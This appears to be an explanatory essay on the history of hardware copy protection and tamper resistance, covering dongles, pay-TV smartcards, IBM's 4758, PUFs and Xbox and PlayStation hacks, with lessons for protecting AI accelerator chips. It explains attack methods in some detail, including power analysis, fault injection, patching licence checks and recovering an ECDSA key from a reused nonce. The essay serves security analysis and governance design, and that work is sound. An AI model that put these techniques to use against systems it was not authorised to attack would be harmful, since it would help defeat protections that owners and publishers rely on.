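Liutkevicius, Vrubliauskas and Kazanavicius of Kaunas University of Technology timed how long it takes to make a program ignore its dongle (*Assessment of Dongle-based Software Copy Protection Combined with Additional Protection Methods*, 2011). They wrote a small program in three versions, in C++, C# and Java, that read the identification number of a commercial USB dongle and compared it with a stored value. Using common tools, they bypassed the check in about ten minutes in the C++ version and five in each of the others.

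They then added protections to the program. Obfuscation rewrites code to make it hard for people to follow, but they broke the obfuscated versions in only three to eight minutes. An obfuscator can't rename the functions in the dongle maker's library, so the calls to it stood out, and the maker's guide explained what each function did. Packing keeps a program compressed or encrypted until it runs. They broke one packed version in about 15 minutes with an old unpacking tool from the internet. The only version they failed to break was a C# program that was both obfuscated and packed.

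Commercial programs probably take longer to crack, because the researchers wrote their own target program, which did almost nothing except check the dongle. Thales' *License Dongles as Part of a Flexible Software Security Strategy* estimates that a skilled person needs a couple of hours. This is a fairly frank estimate from a company that sells dongles, but Thales also sells the more elaborate protection it recommends instead.

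Zafer's tutorial shows why the dongle's quality mattered so little. Its example is Cevirmen, an English-to-Turkish translation program that used a HASP. Zafer connected lights to the parallel port, and they flashed whenever the program communicated with the dongle. The program checked the dongle in many places, but always through the same routine. The routine confirmed that a dongle was present, requested the four codes for a seed, compared them with stored values and returned 1 for success or 0 for failure. Zafer changed it to always return 1, so every check passed.

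A check that returns a single yes or no is only as strong as the code that reads the result. Zafer's patch would have been no harder to make if Aladdin had used a 64-bit challenge and an unbreakable cipher. Thales recommends putting many different calls to the dongle throughout a program, and Collberg suggests adding bogus ones. Liutkevicius and colleagues thought that extra calls would delay an attacker by only a few minutes. That seems too pessimistic in general, given how well *Dungeon Master*'s repeated checks with delayed effects held up.

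An AI chip has an advantage over a dongle because the code that decides whether to allow use can run inside the chip, where secure boot makes it hard for the holder to patch. A single decision is still a convenient target for fault injection, so some proposed off-switches for AI chips spread the decision across many circuits.

### Moving part of the program into the dongle

Cevirmen only compared the dongle's codes with the values it expected. Zafer pointed out that Cevirmen could have used the codes to decrypt something, or even as instructions in the program. An attacker who forced the check to succeed would then have had a program with missing pieces. Thales recommends a version of this, in which the publisher encrypts the program or its data and uses the dongle to decrypt it.

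Encryption works well against someone who never gets hold of a dongle, but a paying customer can save the decrypted result, as crackers did with protected CDs. To prevent that, the dongle has to compute something new each time, using data the publisher couldn't have known in advance.

Thales' *Protecting With AppOnChip (NG Engine)* describes a commercial system that does this. The publisher chooses some of the program's functions, and a tool replaces the code of each with a placeholder, then encrypts and signs the removed code and stores it with the program. When the program reaches a placeholder, it sends the encrypted function to the dongle, which decrypts it, runs it and returns only the output. The function's readable code never appears in the computer's memory, and patching the placeholder to return "yes" achieves nothing because the attacker has to supply the right output for every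 input.

An attacker can try to work out the missing function by observing it. With a genuine dongle, the attacker can choose inputs, record the outputs and write a replacement that gives the same results. Simple functions offer little protection:

- If the input is one byte, there are only 256 cases, and a table covers them all.
- If the function has the form y = ax + b, two observations with different inputs reveal a and b. A polynomial of degree d requires d + 1.
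- If the function always receives the same data, the attacker can replay one recorded output.
- If an earlier release contained the same function without protection, the attacker can copy it from there.

The last two are warnings from Thales itself, which also advises publishers to protect large functions central to the program. A function is much harder to rebuild if it combines several inputs, branches on their values and stores data from earlier calls. The attacker can't tell from a sample of outputs whether some rare input leads to different behaviour. For an engineer using a cracked design program, an error that appears once in ten thousand calculations might be worse than a program that doesn't start.

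In 2003, Zhang and Gupta proposed a way to automatically choose which code to hide. Their method uses slicing, which finds the statements in a program that affect a particular variable. Those statements run on a secure machine, and the rest run on the customer's. They argued that recovering the hidden part would be complex, but didn't show that it was impossible. Liutkevicius and colleagues also believed that dongles that run code were very hard to break, but they hadn't yet tested any.

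The price of this protection is speed. Thales warns that a dongle can't match the computer's main processor and that protecting a time-critical function can slow a program significantly. For a rough idea of the difference, Intel's *Performance* says that code in a small security processor built into Intel's own computer chips runs about 1,500 times slower than on the main processor. If a fraction f of a program's work moves to a device that is s times slower, the running time is multiplied by

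(1 − f) + fs.

If the dongle takes 1,500 times as long as the computer to do the same work (s = 1,500), moving a thousandth of the work to the dongle makes the program take about 2.5 times as long, and moving a ten-thousandth adds about 15 per cent. These figures leave out the time needed to send code and data to the device. A Thales dongle holds only one function at a time, so a program that alternates between two protected functions has to keep uploading them.

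The publisher therefore needs functions that are important, complicated and rarely called, and many programs have no obvious candidates. In *Crypto to defend chip IP*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Klimov (2006) wrote that publishers could either put major functions in the dongle, which would greatly complicate development, or just check that a dongle was present, in which case any skilled person could remove the check. He thought that dongles could protect a game through its valuable first month but were almost useless for programs with a long life.

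Putting the secret key in the main processor would avoid the need for a slow dongle. Collberg describes XOM, a Stanford design in which programs stay encrypted in memory and the processor decrypts them internally. Each program has its own key, and even the operating system can't read the program's data. The researchers only simulated XOM in software, and encrypted programs still ran more slowly than ordinary ones. Today's trusted execution environments use a similar idea, which is much more practical for AI models than sending part of the calculation to a small separate chip.

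### Meters, shared dongles and licence servers

Many dongles also limited how long or how often a customer could use a program. Zafer lists HASP models with their own clocks, which were useful because a customer could set back the clock on a PC. Thales describes attackers who try to change a dongle's memory to turn a used-up licence into a permanent one. Its dongles keep licence terms in a section of memory that the protected program can read but can't overwrite, and the publisher changes the terms through remote updates.

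A customer can also get around a limit with a genuine dongle and an unmodified program, because a correct answer proves that a dongle is connected somewhere but gives little indication of who is using the program. Under some operating systems, several people could connect to one computer by remote desktop and all use the program through its single dongle. Programs protected by Thales now detect remote desktops and do not run on them unless the licence allows it.

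According to Anderson, licence servers arrived in 1988 and acted as dongles shared by all the computers on a company's network. A company could, for example, buy the right to run a program on up to 20 machines at once. Attackers could still patch the program to ignore the server, but large companies became less willing to use patched software after publishers sued a few of them. Regular security updates later made it unwise to keep running an old cracked copy.

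Most publishers of cheaper software had already given up on technical protection. Anderson mentions that dongles interfered with one another, that protection got in the way of backups, and that some people who tried a pirated program later bought it. Since the early 2010s, much of the industry has sold subscriptions and kept some or all of the program on its own servers, so customers never receive that code and can't remove checks from it.

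Dongles are still useful where a program can't contact a server. Thales recommends them for uses that include high-security sites without internet access. An offline dongle has to protect its secrets for as long as the customer owns it, and nobody is monitoring for duplicates, so its security depends on how well its chip resists attack. Some manufacturers have therefore used smartcard chips, which banks and pay-TV companies had already spent years trying to protect.

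## Smartcards and secure modules, 1990 to the 2010s

Anderson first heard a smartcard sales pitch in 1986, when he worked in a bank. The salesman said the cards were secure because the machinery to make them cost $20 million. In *Tamper Resistance* he adds that, according to industry executives, no customer would pay for serious security until about 1995. Weak security was reasonable for a phone's SIM card, because someone who broke into their own SIM could only charge calls to their own account, but people had a much better reason to break satellite television cards.

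### The key in the subscriber's card

A satellite broadcaster sends the same scrambled signal to everyone under the satellite. *Copyright and DRM* explains how a paying subscriber's set-top box unscrambled it. About twice a second the box needed a new number, called a control word, which the subscriber's smartcard computed from a series of broadcast messages:

CW = MAC(K; M₁, M₂, M₃, M₄)

Here M₁ to M₄ are the messages, and MAC is a function whose output nobody can predict without the key K. Every subscriber's card contained the same K. The broadcaster could also address a message to one card and order it to stop working.

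The first attacks didn't target K. Some early systems switched on every channel for new customers and later broadcast orders to switch off the ones they hadn't bought. Some customers blocked these orders with a device fitted between the box and the card. Others taped over the contact that supplied the higher voltage the card needed to change its permanent memory, so the card couldn't record the orders.

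Anyone who extracted K could make new cards that ignored such orders. Demand was strong, partly because Europeans had watched *Star Trek* on UK satellite channels for years until it was scrambled in 1993, and viewers in Germany had no legal way to get it. By mid-1995 Sky, the main UK satellite broadcaster, was losing 5% of its revenue to pirate cards. Most came from mail-order sellers in Dublin, where selling forged cards was still legal. One pirate, Chris Cary, paid a Canadian company $105,000 to reverse-engineer Sky's card.

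Pirates could clone a new card within months. Broadcasters didn't want to replace their cards more than once a year, because each cost several dollars and most subscriptions brought in less than $20 a month. Instead, they bought clones and looked for differences from the genuine cards. One effective trick was to broadcast a message containing program code for the cards to run. If a clone's processor gave a different result from the genuine chip, even through an accident of timing, the broadcaster could feed that result into the MAC, and the clone would produce useless control words.

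The Eurocrypt system could shut out a single card. It arranged the cards as the leaves of a binary tree, and each card held the keys of all the groups on its path to the top. To exclude one card, the broadcaster sent a new master key encrypted under the keys of groups that didn't include that card. A tree of ten million cards has 24 levels and needs about two messages per level, so fewer than fifty messages could change the key for everyone else. The broadcaster still had to find out which card's key the pirates were using.

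Sky eventually won a private prosecution against Cary, and Anderson credits legal action with much of the industry's improvement.

### Anderson and Kuhn's warning

Some pirates used security chips too, presumably to stop rivals from copying their clones. Slides in Kuhn's *Attacks on Pay-TV* show a device that used a Dallas Semiconductor DS5002FP in place of a Sky card's processor. A European signals security agency had called this family of chips the most secure processors on general sale.

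Anderson and Kuhn's *Tamper Resistance: a Cautionary Note* (1996) reports that Kuhn broke the DS5002FP in a student laboratory, using an ordinary PC and about $300 of extra equipment. He developed the attack in less than three months.

The chip kept its program in separate memory in encrypted form and decrypted each byte as needed. The key stayed inside the chip, and one version had a metal layer that erased the key if anyone tried to probe through it. Kuhn could attack the chip without the key because it encrypted one byte at a time, so each address had only 256 possible encrypted values. His circuit replaced the real encrypted instructions with guesses and monitored how the processor reacted.

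One of the processor's instructions was three bytes long and sent its third byte to the output pins. Kuhn tried combinations of the first two encrypted bytes, at over 300 a second, until the output depended on the third. Trying all 65,536 combinations takes less than four minutes. He then tried all 256 values of the third byte, which gave him the complete decryption table for one address. Each further address typically took fewer than 2,500 attempts, because he could reuse what he had learned. Once he had tables for enough consecutive addresses, he encrypted a short program that made the chip output everything in its memory.

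Ordinary smartcards were easier. Anderson and Kuhn removed the packaging from a working card's chip with $30 of supplies from a pharmacy. They also explained how a brief disturbance of the clock or power supply could empty a card's memory. Security chips often had a loop that sent out a fixed number of bytes, counting down after each one and stopping at zero. If the disturbance spoiled the instruction that counted down or tested for zero, the loop carried on through the rest of the memory, possibly including the keys. (Attackers later used similar disturbances against games consoles.)

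"Tamper Resistance: A Cautionary Note" (1996) concluded that manufacturers' claims had gone untested for a remarkably long time and deserved scepticism. It recommended that independent experts attack products before sale, and that systems be designed to survive the compromise of a moderate number of devices. Some of its evidence came from unnamed sources, but it also described a working attack on a Dallas Semiconductor chip that was one of the best available.

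They also looked for devices designed to resist a well-funded opponent with unsupervised access. The only examples they found were sensors for verifying arms treaties. One seismic sensor sat in a steel tube in a drill hole filled with concrete, and inspectors could visit at random. The sensor only had to reveal tampering. Protecting a secret was harder, and for nuclear firing codes the military relied on both explosives and armed guards. Tests of one control device showed that millimetre-wide fragments of its chip survived the protective explosion. Its programmers then split each key into two parts and stored them more than a millimetre apart.

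A senior official at a military agency read a draft and agreed that no chip could keep its contents from a capable, motivated opponent. He said a designer could at most make an attack slower and more expensive.

### Needles, ion beams and light

Attackers who probed a chip with needles usually targeted the bus, the wires that carry data between the processor and memory. Following earlier industry guidance, programmers had made cards check their whole memory at start-up, so anyone recording the bus got a complete copy. Pay-TV companies responded by storing spare keys and algorithms in the card and activating them only when clones appeared, so a recording of normal use before then missed them.

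To read a smartcard's memory, Oliver Kömmerling damaged the part of the processor that let a program jump from one place to another. The processor then stepped through the memory in order and put all of its contents on the bus, where a needle could read them.

In 1995 the chipmaker STM added a sensor mesh, a fine wire that zigzagged across the top of the chip between grounded lines. If the chip detected a break or short circuit when it powered up, it overwrote its keys. But a smartcard has no battery, so an attacker could work on the mesh while the chip was off. A laboratory with a focused ion beam could make an insulated metal contact through a gap in the mesh and leave the sensor wire intact. Later meshes had several sensor wires carrying real signals, which made the work slower and more delicate.

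Manufacturers also moved secret algorithms from software into circuits, so that a copy of the memory was no longer enough to build a clone. The pirates had to reconstruct thousands of logic gates. Anderson and Kuhn describe a Cambridge team that removed a chip's layers one at a time, photographed each and used a computer to identify the components. The team took two weeks to work out the design of Intel's 80386, a leading PC processor of the late 1980s. They usually needed about six copies of a chip to get it right.

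In 2002 Skorobogatov and Anderson reported a much cheaper way to cause faults. They mounted a camera flashgun on a microscope and pointed it at an exposed chip. Light frees electric charges in silicon, so a transistor that should be off starts to conduct. Replacing the flashgun with a laser let them target a single transistor, such as one in the circuit that recorded whether the chip's memory was locked. The attack needed no contact with the wiring and left the chip's glass coating in place.

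By 2007, as many as seven layers of metal wiring blocked the light from above. Researchers switched to infrared lasers, which shine through silicon, and aimed them at the back of the chip. The laser spot is about a micrometre wide and covers many modern transistors, but Anderson says the technique can still cause single errors in chips with 28-nanometre features.

### How averaging reveals a key

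Power analysis works because a chip's power use depends very slightly on the data it is processing. An attacker can use it without opening the chip. Paul Kocher announced the method in 1998, and Anderson says every smartcard then on the market proved highly vulnerable.

*Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) demonstrates this on a smartcard that encrypts messages with AES. The card first XORs each message byte x with a secret key byte k, then looks up the result in a public table S to get S[x ⊕ k]. The attacker knows x and S and wants to find k.

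They recorded the card's power use during 4,000 encryptions of random messages with the same key. Each recording is called a trace. At the moment of the table lookup, the average reading was 116.9 units when the last bit of S[x ⊕ k] was 1, and 121.9 when it was 0. Individual readings varied by about 10 units either way, so a single trace gives very little information about the bit.

An average is much less noisy. With roughly 2,000 traces in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about

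√(10.7²/2000 + 9.7²/2000) ≈ 0.32 units,

where 10.7 and 9.7 are the standard deviations of the two groups. The real difference of 5 units is more than fifteen times as large and stands out clearly.

The attacker can't sort the traces by the true bit without knowing k, but can test guesses for k. For each guess, the attacker calculates what the last bit would have been for every message, sorts the traces into two groups by that bit, and subtracts one group's average from the other's. If the guess is right, the difference spikes at the moment of the lookup. A wrong guess splits the traces almost at random, so the difference is much smaller.

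Kocher and colleagues tried all 256 possible values of the first key byte, and the correct one, 103, produced the large spikes. They could reuse the same traces for the other fifteen bytes, so finding the whole key took 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of an infeasible search through 2¹²⁸ keys.

The original paper by Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, *Differential Power Analysis*, attacked an older cipher, DES, in the same way. They said that suitable measuring equipment cost less than $400 and that they had extracted keys from almost 50 products. Their defences included making the signal smaller and adding noise, but neither fully prevents the attack. If the noise doubles, the attacker needs four times as many traces. It is better to change the key after each transaction using an irreversible calculation, so that the attacker can't combine traces from different transactions.

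Smartcard makers spent a couple of years adding countermeasures. Anderson suspects that some makers of larger chips left them out to avoid paying royalties, because Kocher's company had patented many of the best ones.

### Modules that erase themselves

Banks' computers needed the keys for checking every customer's PIN, but the banks didn't want their own programmers to see those keys. From the 1970s, banks bought hardware security modules, which were small computers in strong metal boxes. Opening the lid cut the power to the memory that held the keys.

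Maintenance engineers were the main weakness. An engineer could disable the lid switch on one visit and take the keys on the next. Manufacturers moved the batteries outside the protected part and set the other components in hard epoxy, but a patient attacker could scrape the epoxy away with a knife and touch a probe to a chip.

In the mid-1980s IBM wrapped an experimental module called µABYSS in four layers of very fine wire before setting it in epoxy. A break in the wire would erase the keys. An attacker could still slowly sandblast the epoxy until the wires showed, then bridge them. In 2018 Skorobogatov used acid to expose a running, battery-powered chip with similar protection.

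IBM's 4758, a card that plugged into a server, improved on this. According to Weingart's 1999 slides, *4758 PCI Cryptographic Adapter/Secure Processor*, older designs either weren't good enough or couldn't be manufactured. The 4758 had a plastic membrane with four overlapping zigzag conductors. IBM set the membrane in a chemically similar plastic, which made it hard for an attacker to find the conductors, let alone connect to them. An aluminium shield inside the membrane and a filter on the power supply blocked the signals used in side-channel attacks.

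The membrane was always on, unlike a smartcard's mesh. Anderson and Kuhn noted that memory chips of the time could keep their contents on less than a microampere. Ten years at that current takes less than 90 milliampere-hours, which a small lithium battery can supply.

Cutting the power doesn't erase memory immediately, however. Below about −20°C, the contents can survive for several seconds, and at the temperature of liquid nitrogen they last for minutes. Memory that holds the same key for years can also retain an imprint. In one module, about 90% of the relevant bits returned to their old values when the power came on. The 4758 therefore also erased its secrets if it detected radiation, abnormal voltage or extreme temperatures, as Tech Monitor reported.

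Anderson and his students worked on the 4758 from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way to attack its hardware. They had broken many other devices, so their failure is good evidence that the design was strong, although a government laboratory that had succeeded might have kept quiet.

Clayton and Bond (2003) broke the banking software that most customers ran on the module, the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), which was supposed to require two people for sensitive operations. Their attack combined several flaws in the software's commands and aimed to extract a key that could be used to calculate customers' PINs. According to their announcement, reposted by falbala (2001) on a French Linux site, the attack needed about 20 minutes with the module, one employee's permission to combine key parts, and a $995 circuit board to search for keys by brute force. In the version Levy posted to a security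 mailing list, they warned that a dishonest branch manager with a clever teenager could do the same.

Todd Arnold (2002) of IBM wrote that the company had fixed the flaw and knew of no criminal use of it. Modules running other software weren't vulnerable to this attack. The membrane worked as designed throughout the attack, which only used commands that the module accepted.

### The gap between levels 3 and 4

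The 4758 was the first device to reach level 4 of FIPS 140-1, the 1994 version of the US standard, according to Smith, Perez and colleagues in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*. Level 4 requires alarms on every side of the device, while level 3 requires them only on covers and doors, so drilling through the wall of a level 3 box may not trigger one. IBM's engineers had proposed six levels, but the government adopted the first three and made the sixth its level 4, which left a wide gap between levels 3 and 4. Anderson says an attacker can sometimes defeat level 3 with a Swiss army knife, and that few bankers who buy such modules know about the gap. IBM also sold a version of the 4758 certified at level 3, the Model 13, which IBM (2000) describes as the same basic device with weaker tamper detection.

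A certificate also covers only what the laboratory tested. The 4758's level 4 rating applied to the hardware, so it did not rule out the flaws in the banking software. Anderson also mentions a smartcard whose operating system had a very high rating but ran on a chip with no real defence against probing. Manufacturers choose and pay the laboratory, so they have a reason to pick a lenient one. A rule that only required AI chips to have "FIPS 140 certification" could therefore provide very little assurance.

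### Keys from manufacturing variation

Even if a chip is well protected, an attacker can steal its key before the key is loaded. Edward Snowden reported that the British intelligence agency GCHQ had broken into the systems that the SIM card maker Gemalto used to load keys, and had copied the keys for millions of cards. A chip that creates its own key avoids this risk.

A physical unclonable function (PUF) derives the key from tiny differences between chips that the factory can't control. The most common type uses ordinary memory cells. When the power comes on, slight differences between the two halves of each cell make most cells settle on the same value every time. The resulting pattern of 0s and 1s differs from chip to chip. The chip can regenerate its key from this pattern at each start, so it doesn't need to store the key while the power is off.

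Some cells are unreliable, so the chip needs error correction. In a simple scheme, the chip makes 15 copies of each bit of a randomly chosen key, combines them by XOR with the start-up values of 15 cells, and stores the results. At the next start, it applies XOR again with the new cell values and takes a majority vote to recover each key bit. If each cell independently has a one-in-twenty chance of changing, the chance of any error in a 128-bit key is about one in 40,000. The stored results don't need to be secret as long as each cell is equally likely to settle on 0 or 1, but if the cells favour one value, the results reveal information about the key, and using more cells per bit reveals more.

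With a PUF, an attacker can't find the key by reading the chip's permanent memory. Reading permanent memory became a realistic threat in 2016, when Franck Courbon, Skorobogatov and Chris Woods showed how to do it with an electron microscope. Anderson says the method can now recover 256K of data with perhaps six wrong bits. But even a chip with a PUF has to use the key, and while it does, an attacker can probe the bus, cause faults or measure the chip's power consumption.

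Some manufacturers wanted a "strong" PUF, in which the chip's natural variation would directly determine its responses to a huge number of different challenges, with no separate cipher. Researchers have used machine learning to predict the responses of leading designs. A PUF can also become less secure if the factory improves its process, because factories try to remove the variation that the PUF depends on.

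### What it costs to attack the next chip

The attacks differ most in how much they cost to repeat. The figures in the table are from different years and come from Anderson and Kuhn, Kocher and colleagues, and Anderson.

| Attack | Equipment | Skill and time | Effect on the device | The next device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn's attack on the Dallas chip | A PC and about $300 | Under three months to develop | None | Repeat an automatic search |
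| Power analysis | Under $400 for sampling | Statistics, and often thousands of traces | None | Repeat the measurements |
| Microprobing | $30 to expose the chip, plus a second-hand probing station | Practice, and finding the right wires | Loses its packaging; some chips may fail | Repeat by hand |
| Ion-beam editing | About $100 an hour to rent | A skilled operator | Permanent changes | Repeat at known locations |
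| Copying the full circuit | About $30,000 for 100,000 gates | Commercial laboratory work | Uses up several chips | The circuit is already known |

The last column hardly mattered for pay-TV cards, because they shared a master key. Copying the full circuit still makes later attacks easier when each chip has its own key, because the attacker can test them in a simulation and learn exactly where to aim.

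Anderson's estimates have changed with the technology. In 2001 he knew of nothing that could make a smartcard resist a skilled and determined attacker. By 2007 he thought an attack might take a year and over a million dollars, with no certainty of success. In 2020 he expected the cost of cloning a card to fall to tens of thousands of dollars, and perhaps to thousands. The features on security chips had stopped shrinking at about 100 nanometres, while the instruments for examining chips kept improving. AI accelerators have far smaller features, which should make them harder to probe, but their manufacturers need instruments that can find faults at that scale, and attackers might use the same instruments.

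### Why a sensor wrapping doesn't suit a large processor

The 4758 is the best precedent for a chip that keeps secrets from its holder, but it gave off little heat, which made it easier to seal than an AI accelerator would be. Its processor was a slow 486-type chip, common in PCs of the early 1990s. Anderson and Kuhn pointed out that sealing a device limits the power it can use, and an AI accelerator can use hundreds of watts.

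A rough calculation shows the size of the problem. When heat P passes through a layer of thickness d and area A, the temperature difference across the layer is

ΔT = Pd / kA,

where k measures how well the material conducts heat. Suppose the wrapping is 2 millimetres of ordinary plastic (k of about 0.2 watts per metre per degree) with a total area of 200 square centimetres. A module that produces 10 watts would be 5°C hotter inside than out. At 700 watts, the difference would be 350°C, and the processor would fail long before it got that hot.

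Better heat-conducting materials would help, but accelerators normally need metal or flowing liquid almost directly against the chip. The designer must either leave an opening in the wrapping for the cooling system or put part of that system inside. The power supply and the fast links to other accelerators must also pass through the wrapping. According to Anderson and Kuhn, a larger wrapping is also more prone to false alarms. Each one could put an expensive machine out of service.

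A designer could instead put only the keys in a small, well-protected module next to the accelerator. That works for a signature or a licence check, as long as the accelerator can verify the answer, but not for model weights, because the accelerator needs them in readable form to compute with them. If the module decrypted the weights and sent them to the accelerator, an attacker could tap the connection, as pirates did with the two-chip pay-TV card. The accelerator therefore needs its own keys and protection, unless the whole server sits inside a tamper-detecting enclosure.

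## Game consoles, phones and graphics cards, 2001 to 2026

A console maker has to sell a fast processor, a graphics chip and ordinary memory on a fan-cooled circuit board for a few hundred dollars, so it can't wrap its product in a sensor mesh as IBM did. The buyer can reach many of the wires between the chips. Microsoft's first Xbox, released in November 2001, had the same weakness as the two-chip pay-TV card.

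### The key on the Xbox's circuit board

The Xbox was essentially a cheap PC. Microsoft sold it at a loss and made its money on games, so it wanted to keep copied games, unlicensed software and Linux, the free operating system, off the console. As Huang (2002) explains in *Keeping Secrets in Hardware*, Microsoft hid a 512-byte program in the southbridge, a support chip that connects the processor to slower parts such as the disk. When the console was switched on, the processor fetched and ran this program, which used a 128-bit key to decrypt a loader held in an ordinary memory chip. The loader then decrypted the operating system, which checked the signature on each game.

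The hidden program and its key crossed the Xbox's circuit board unencrypted on their way to the processor. Microsoft relied on the speed of the connection to keep them secret. Steil (2005) says in *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* that a former employee confirmed the developers thought nobody could listen in on it.

Andrew Huang, a graduate student at MIT, found the key to the Xbox's encrypted loader by tapping the link between the console's two support chips. He chose this link because it had only ten signals, which ran in parallel lines across the board. Tapping the main memory would have meant connecting to 128 data wires, and opening the southbridge would have required a specialist laboratory. Huang soldered a small adapter to the link and recorded the traffic with a reprogrammable chip. He didn't know where the key was in the recording, so his computer tried every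 run of 16 consecutive bytes until one decrypted the loader into something that looked like a program. The work took three weeks of his spare time and cost about $50 per board, while a commercial analyser for the same link cost at least $25,000.

Every Xbox contained the same key, so Huang's recording was a class break. It also exposed a second mistake. After decrypting the loader, the hidden program compared only its last four bytes with a fixed value. Microsoft seems to have assumed that any change to the loader would scramble everything after it, including those four bytes. But the cipher, RC4, simply XORs the data with a stream of bytes generated from the key. If p is an original byte and c its encrypted form, anyone who knows p can replace it with another byte p′ by storing

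c′ = c ⊕ p ⊕ p′,

and the rest of the loader decrypts as before. The check therefore protected only the four bytes it looked at.

Companies began selling Xbox modchips, small circuits that fed the processor modified software. Early modchips needed 31 soldered wires. Later ones needed nine, because the Xbox would load its software through a second connection if its memory chip appeared to be empty. The factory used that connection to program new consoles.

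Microsoft scrapped thousands of southbridges and made new ones with a different key and an additional check. Steil's group, the Xbox Linux Project, extracted the new hidden program within days of getting a revised console. They connected one pin of the processor to ground, which activated a compatibility feature left over from 1980s PCs. The processor then started from the ordinary memory chip and ran the group's own code, which read out the hidden program. The new check also had a known flaw. It gave the same result when two particular bits of a 32-bit word were both flipped, and that change was enough to redirect a jump instruction.

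Other attacks didn't require opening the console. Several games failed to check the length of text in a saved game, such as the player's name, so an overlong name could overwrite part of the program. Xbox games ran with full control of the machine, so a hacked saved game on a USB stick was enough to start Linux. Microsoft blocked one vulnerable program after another until it reached one that many existing game discs needed to run. Blocking it would have broken games customers had already bought.

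The signature on the games themselves was sound, and the attackers never needed to break it.

### The PlayStation 3's repeated number

Sony's PlayStation 3 came out in 2006 with a much longer chain of checks. An isolated core in the main processor decrypted and verified the software, and a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system, controlled access to memory and hardware. Sony also let owners install Linux through a feature called OtherOS.

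Sony left OtherOS out of the slimmer model it introduced in 2009. George Hotz, already known for unlocking iPhones, then got into the hypervisor of an older console by using OtherOS and disturbing the console's memory with hardware. Sony responded by removing OtherOS from the older consoles too. Later in 2010, a USB device called PSJailbreak took over the console's operating system. That was enough for piracy, because the hypervisor didn't check that the operating system and games were unmodified.

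*Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010), presented at a conference in Berlin that December, showed how the group had gone further. The isolated core copied Sony's list of withdrawn programs from shared memory without checking the list's stated length, so an overlong list could overwrite the code next to it. The group used this flaw to obtain decryption keys, which let them read Sony's software. To sign their own software, they still needed Sony's private key, which was not in the console.

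Sony signed its software with ECDSA, a common signature scheme based on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them. A starting point G is public, and so is n, the number of different points you can reach by repeatedly adding G to itself. The private key is a number d, and the public key is the point dG, the sum of d copies of G. If n is large, nobody knows a practical way to calculate d from dG.

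To sign a message, the signer first reduces it to a number z. The signer then picks a secret random number k, called a nonce, and computes

r = the x-coordinate of kG, modulo n

s = (z + rd)/k, modulo n.

The signature is the pair (r, s). Dividing by a number modulo n means multiplying by its inverse. For example, dividing by 8 modulo 23 is the same as multiplying by 3, because 8 × 3 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23.

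One signature gives an outsider one equation with two unknowns, k and d. Sony used the same k repeatedly. Two signatures with the same k also have the same r, so the mistake is easy to spot. Subtracting one equation from the other removes d:

s₁ − s₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/k

and therefore

k = (z₁ − z₂)/(s₁ − s₂)

d = (s₁k − z₁)/r,

all modulo n. Suppose n = 23 and r = 3, and the two signatures have (z₁, s₁) = (4, 5) and (z₂, s₂) = (10, 20). Then z₁ − z₂ = −6, which is 17 modulo 23, and s₁ − s₂ = −15, which is 8. So k = 17/8 = 17 × 3 = 51, which is 5 modulo 23. The private key is d = (5 × 5 − 4)/3 = 21/3 = 7. The second signature gives the same answer, since (20 × 5 − 10)/3 = 30, which is also 7 modulo 23. Real keys are far longer, but the calculation has the same few steps and a computer finishes it instantly.

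According to SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011), Hotz published the console's root key four days after the talk. Anyone could then sign a program that consoles already sold would accept as Sony's. Sony could not update or revoke two of the earliest loaders in the chain.

The attackers calculated this key from signatures that Sony had published, so better protection for the chip would not have kept it secret. A signer can avoid the mistake by calculating the nonce k from the private key and the message, so that different messages get different nonces even if the random number generator fails. The mistake continued after the PlayStation case. *Randomness of random in Cisco ASA*, a presentation by the French security agency ANSSI and the company CryptoExperts, reports about 82,000 duplicated nonces among some 313,000 certificates created by Cisco network devices.

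### Letting owners run their own code

Steil thought the Xbox's security was broken quickly partly because Microsoft used one system to keep out Linux users, hobbyists who wrote their own programs and people who copied games. These groups had little in common, but a single break would serve all of them. Linux users did not attack the PlayStation 2 because Sony officially supported Linux on it, so the console had fewer attackers and took longer to break.

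bushing and colleagues made a similar argument with a table of devices. The original Xbox lasted four months, the Xbox 360 a year, Nintendo's Wii one month and the first iPhone 11 days. In most cases, the first attackers wanted to run Linux or their own programs, and piracy followed as a side effect. The PlayStation 3 lasted about four years. By the group's count, it fell 12 months after Sony closed it to Linux.

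The pattern is suggestive, but both accounts come from people who wanted to run their own software and had a reason to blame closed systems. The PlayStation 2 also had a piracy problem despite its official Linux. The PlayStation 3's signing mistake would have been just as damaging if Sony had kept OtherOS and someone had looked for flaws. Allowing owners to run their own code seems to reduce the number of skilled people who look for them.

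### Twelve years of the Xbox One

Microsoft released the Xbox One in 2013, and its lowest layer of protection survived until March 2026. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* describes the design. A small security processor starts first and runs about 19 kilobytes of code fixed in the silicon. This code checks two signatures before any other software can run. It also isolates parts of memory from each other and adds random delays, so an attacker can't easily predict when a given instruction will run. Microsoft had disabled the debugging connections. The start-up code was inside the main chip, so it no longer crossed the circuit board as it had in 2001.

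Markus Gaasedelen, a security researcher, defeated the design by fault injection, disturbing the chip's power supply twice during one start-up. The first fault stopped the code from switching on memory isolation, and the second made the processor run data that he had supplied. He had to develop new tools to tell what the chip was doing, according to an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026).

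Each fault worked about once in a hundred tries, so both worked together about once in 10,000:

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000.

If each start-up took one second, 10,000 tries would take a little under three hours and have about a 63 per cent chance of success. Finding the right settings beforehand took millions of tries. Layers of protection are useful against faults because each additional independent fault required multiplies the number of tries an attacker needs. A third with the same odds would have raised that number to about a million for each successful attack.

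The attack gives the attacker full control of the security processor before it has checked any signature, and reveals all later stages of the software. Microsoft can't fix this because the code is permanent. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* says the attack is limited to the original model and too impractical for widespread use.

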